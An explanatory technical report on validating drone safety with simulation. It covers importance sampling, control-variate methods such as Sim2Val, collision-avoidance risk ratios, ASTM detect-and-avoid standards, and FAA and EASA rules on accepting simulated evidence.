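The failure rate has two parts, one for failures whose causes the simulator reproduces and one for all other failures. Simulated hours provide evidence only about the first part, and only to the extent that the simulator models those causes correctly. The 10,000 real hours are the only evidence about the second part, and they are consistent with a rate of up to 300 failures per million hours.

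Suppose water in the motors causes one crash per 20,000 hours, and the simulator doesn't model water. There is a 61% chance that the team sees no such crash in its 10,000 real hours. If the team then adds its simulated and real flight hours together, it will report fewer than one failure per million hours, when the drone's true rate is at least 50 per million.

Giving simulated hours a fixed, lower weight doesn't solve the problem, because a team could still meet any target by buying more computers. If each simulated hour counted as a hundredth of a real hour, the team could run 300 million of them and reach the same total.

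### Importance sampling

Simulation can still measure how often a drone fails under the conditions it does model. When failures are rare, most simulated flights are uneventful, so testers run dangerous conditions more often than they really occur. Importance sampling corrects the count afterwards. As before, w(s) is the share of real flights that take place under scenario s. If the tester draws that scenario with probability q(s), the estimated failure rate after N flights is

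p̂ = (1/N) · Σ [w(s_i) / q(s_i)] · x_i

where x_i is 1 if flight i failed and 0 if it passed. A failure in a scenario that the tester ran 50 times too often counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

In the earlier gust example, the drone crashes on one in 10 gusty flights and one in 10,000 calm ones, and the true rate is about 1.1 crashes per 1,000 flights. The table shows the results to expect if half of 10,000 simulated flights are gusty.

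| | Gusty | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real flights, w | 1% | 99% |
| Share of simulated flights, q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each crash, w / q | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected crashes | 500 | 0.5 |
| Expected crashes after weighting | 10 | 0.99 |

The weighted total is 10.99 crashes per 10,000 flights, which matches the true rate. An estimate made this way is typically off by about 13%, compared with 30% for 10,000 flights in their natural proportions, so the method needs about a fifth as many flights for the same accuracy.

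Most of the remaining error comes from the calm flights, because one calm crash counts as much as 99 gusty ones. If the tester had simulated only gusty flights, the formula would have returned 1.0 crashes per 1,000, and nothing in that result would have shown that the calm flights were missing. So every condition in which the drone might fail needs some chance of being drawn.

The tester also has to know q(s), the probability that the search would produce scenario s, which is hard to calculate for a guided search such as GARL's genetic algorithm. The tester can instead use the search to find dangerous regions, then draw a new sample that covers those regions more heavily than the rest.

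However many flights the tester runs, the result is the failure rate of the simulated drone. Suppose the simulator makes gusts too gentle, and the real drone crashes on one in four gusty flights instead of one in 10. The real rate is then 2.6 crashes per 1,000 flights, but more simulated flights only bring the estimate closer to 1.1. An error in w(s) also makes the estimate wrong. If gusts occur on 2% of real flights instead of 1%, the real rate is 2.1 crashes per 1,000 flights, even if the simulated crash rate in gusts is correct.

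### Correcting simulation with a few real flights

A team can measure the simulator's error by flying some scenarios both in simulation and in reality. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine such pairs with a larger number of simulated runs by a statistical method called control variates. Let F_i be the real result of pair i, G_i its simulated result, and G′_j the result of an extra run that exists only in simulation. With n pairs and k extra runs, the estimated real average is

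μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ (F_i − β · G_i) + (1/k) · Σ β · G′_j

where β sets how strongly the simulation influences the answer.

For example, a team measures how close a drone comes to obstacles. Over 20 paired missions, the closest distance averages 2.6 metres in reality and 3.2 in simulation. Over thousands of extra simulated missions, it averages 3.0. The 20 missions were apparently a little easier than usual, since the simulated drone stayed 20 centimetres farther from obstacles in them. With β = 0.8, the formula lowers the real average by 16 centimetres, to 2.44 metres. The simulator overestimated the distance by 60 centimetres in the pairs, but a constant error like this cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

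The best β and the resulting variance are

β = k / (k + n) · Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

Var(μ̂) = Var(F) / n · (1 − k / (k + n) · ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With ample simulation, k / (k + n) is close to 1, and n pairs are worth n / (1 − ρ²) real flights.

| Correlation between simulation and reality | Real flights that 20 pairs are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 22 |
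| 0.65 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 205 |

A correlation of 0.65, about what the circling drone in Flightmare achieved, would save 15 real flights. With 100 extra simulated runs instead of thousands, the 56 in the table falls to 43.

Twenty pairs are also too few to measure the correlation precisely. A measured 0.8 is compatible with a true value from 0.55 to 0.92, which would make the pairs equivalent to between 29 and 127 real flights. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), an optimistic choice of β with few real trials can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. A team with 20 flights should therefore treat the estimate of 56 as a best guess and not claim the full benefit.

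### Why this doesn't shorten the three million hours

Control variates work well for quantities that vary from flight to flight, such as clearance or landing error, but help much less with rare crashes. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 paired flights, two thirds of the simulated failures recurred in real flight, but the correlation between simulated and real failure was only 0.43. Even with unlimited extra simulation, the 1,000 pairs would give an estimate about as precise as 1,230 real flights.

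The method doesn't work if no real flight has failed. Every F_i is then zero, so the covariance is zero, which makes β zero and removes the simulated runs from the formula. The estimated failure rate is zero with no apparent uncertainty, which is wrong. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates average performance, and that targeting known types of failure and measuring the worst outcomes are separate tasks.

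They also assume the scenarios are a fair sample of real use. Test flights often aren't, because engineers pick interesting or dangerous scenarios. Correcting for this would require weighting the scenarios, as in importance sampling.

### Savings reported for cars and robots

Luo and colleagues tested the method on cars and on a four-legged robot. For the cars, they compared real drives with simulated reconstructions of them, and measured the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. For the robot, they measured how accurately it followed commanded speeds.

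| Test | Pairs | Extra simulated runs | Correlation | Real runs needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at intersections | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | 807 |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | About 200 |

The car test achieved a nearly sixfold saving, and by the variance formula, more simulated runs would have increased it. But the simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording of the real drive, which makes a high correlation much easier to achieve. A simulated drone flight through an invented city has no such recording behind it. Flights through scenes reconstructed by Gaussian splatting would resemble the car test more closely.

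Simulation was almost no help for the robot at first. The team then trained a small network on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The best version, trained on 40 pairs, gave a variance 6% lower than the 200 real runs alone. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so matching this without simulation would take only about 13 more real tests. Luo and colleagues put the figure at 38% more, which appears to leave out the pairs used to train the network.

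In a third test, the team used one driving simulation to predict the results of another. Other cars followed fixed paths in the first, which took less compute, and reacted in the second. For one type of scene, 350 paired runs gave as precise an estimate as 715 runs of the second simulation alone. A drone team could similarly use a fast simulator that draws no images to reduce the number of flights it needs in a slow, photorealistic simulated city.

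Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method. Its basic form sets β to 1, so it takes the simulated average and adds the average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs. This can give a less precise estimate than using the real flights alone. For example, if real and simulated results vary equally and their correlation is 0.3, 20 pairs are only as informative as 14 real flights. Newer versions adjust β to avoid this. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies the approach to a robot arm and compares it with control variates, which did better when the correlation was high and the required confidence was modest.

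Paired real and simulated runs are expensive, and old pairs become less useful when the software changes. *X4Val* (2026) describes a way to use unpaired runs, for example when the real data come from an earlier version of the software. It trains a model to predict real results, then uses the predictions as the control variate. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) instead treats the estimate as a betting problem, and infers a robot arm's pick-and-place accuracy from a group of synthetic distributions.

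Nobody can yet say how much these methods would save for drones in a photorealistic city, because the paired flights described earlier are too few or too narrow to give a useful correlation.

### Encounter models and risk ratios

Aviation engineers have used simulation for decades to estimate rare risks, mainly for systems that prevent mid-air collisions. They start each simulation when two aircraft are already close enough that they might collide, rather than simulating millions of hours of ordinary flight in the hope of a near miss.

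An encounter model describes statistically how aircraft fly in such situations: their speeds, heights, turns and climbs, and how these change from second to second. Engineers usually build it from radar recordings. A program then draws a large number of encounters and runs each one twice, with and without the avoidance system. It counts near mid-air collisions, which by the usual definition means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is

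risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 encounters end in a near collision without the system and 300 with it. The risk ratio is 0.15, so the system removes 85% of the risk. The 300 should include any near collisions the system caused, for instance by turning the drone into the path of an aircraft that would have missed it.

To estimate near collisions per flight hour, engineers multiply the risk ratio by figures from outside the simulation. If a drone has one encounter per 100 flight hours, and 2% of encounters would become near collisions without the system, a risk ratio of 0.15 gives 30 near collisions per million hours. The encounter rate has to come from records of real air traffic. If the drone actually has one encounter every 10 hours, the risk is ten times higher with the same system.

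These simulations usually use a formula, rather than realistic images, to set the chance that a pilot or sensor detects the other aircraft at each distance. Such a formula can come from tests with pilots. For *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), researchers at ASSURE, a research alliance funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), put eye-tracking glasses on pilots and had other aircraft fly near them. They then fitted a model of how pilots spot traffic, using data from 137 participants. In models of this kind, the chance of spotting an aircraft in any given second grows with its apparent area, so the chance roughly quadruples when the distance halves.

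The team ran thousands of simulated encounters with the fitted model. In the standard case, a pilot begins to turn 12 seconds after spotting the other aircraft. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the aircraft come 1.2 kilometres closer in that time. ASSURE argues that drones should have to be at least as safe as two human pilots who rely only on their eyes to avoid each other. The FAA has not adopted this as policy.

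The same division of labour could work for hazards on the ground. Suppose a fleet's records show one emergency landing per 10,000 flight hours. If 25% of those landings were unsafe, as in the City Sample trial, the fleet would have 25 unsafe landings per million hours. Because the trial had only 20 landings, the interval around this estimate runs from about 11 to 47, and real landings could easily go worse than simulated ones. A few hundred simulated landings and a few dozen real ones could improve the estimate considerably, whereas waiting for emergencies in ordinary flights would take millions of hours.

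### The ASTM standards

ASTM International publishes the main industry standards for this kind of evidence. Its *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (F3442-25, 2025) is the current version for smaller drones. It applies to drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots in lower-risk airspace, and sets safety thresholds for encounters with crewed aircraft. It assumes no more than one such encounter every four days on average.

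A companion document, ASTM's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), explains how to produce the evidence. Developers first fly real tests and check that their models of sensors, alerts and manoeuvres reproduce the results. They then run the models through many fast simulations to calculate the risk ratio and a second ratio for how often the drone fails to stay "well clear", a wider margin than the one for near collisions. This order addresses the main weakness of importance sampling, because developers test the simulator against reality before anyone relies on its failure rate.

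For a drone in a city, the standard leaves out most of what a photorealistic simulator contains. It does not cover avoiding birds, weather, terrain or obstacles such as cranes, and it does not yet set thresholds for collisions between drones.

The thresholds may also change. ASTM opened *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) in July 2025 to reconsider the risk ratios in light of research, including ASSURE's. The revision is also meant to add guidance on ground obstacles and on new probabilistic definitions of losing separation. Because the definitions have changed, a risk ratio calculated under an older version may not be comparable with one calculated under a newer version.

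### What the FAA and EASA accept

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones in the United States still need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's line of sight. The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the agency submitted the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under review on 3 December. For now, a developer who wants credit for simulated flights generally has to argue for it in a waiver application.

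Under the proposal, drones of up to 1,320 pounds would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead test them against industry standards that the FAA has accepted. Manufacturers could therefore use simulation if the FAA accepted a standard like ASTM's, which requires proof that the simulation is valid. ASTM tells users to check with the authority first.

In Europe, the amount of evidence required depends on the risk of the operation. SORA sets 17 safety objectives, and a flight over a large city near an airport needs much stronger proof than a low flight over a test range. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) brought version 2.5 of SORA into force in September 2025 and kept version 2.0 in force. At a medium level of assurance, version 2.0 lets an operator prove emergency procedures by dedicated flight tests or by a simulation that the operator has shown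 to be valid for that purpose. For operations at the two highest risk levels, EASA guidance written before version 2.5 requires a type certificate, the formal design approval that crewed aircraft also need.

A British military airworthiness regulation, *RA5812 Issue 2*, is more explicit than "valid for that purpose" about how much proof a simulation needs. It grades simulations by how strongly their results influence a decision and by what would happen if the decision were wrong. By these criteria, a simulation needs little proof if it only helps a team choose its next test flight, but a great deal if it replaces test flights over a crowd.

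The evidence required also depends on what the simulator imitates. *Using simulation*, guidance from the University of York, calls for detailed agreement with raw data from real sensors when a simulation is used to test how a machine senses its surroundings. Photorealism alone would not be enough. In flight, the variance of AirSim's 2017 accelerometer model was about 5,400 times too small, so the model would fail such a check for testing an autopilot's vibration filter. The error would matter much less for testing whether the drone obeys a command to land.
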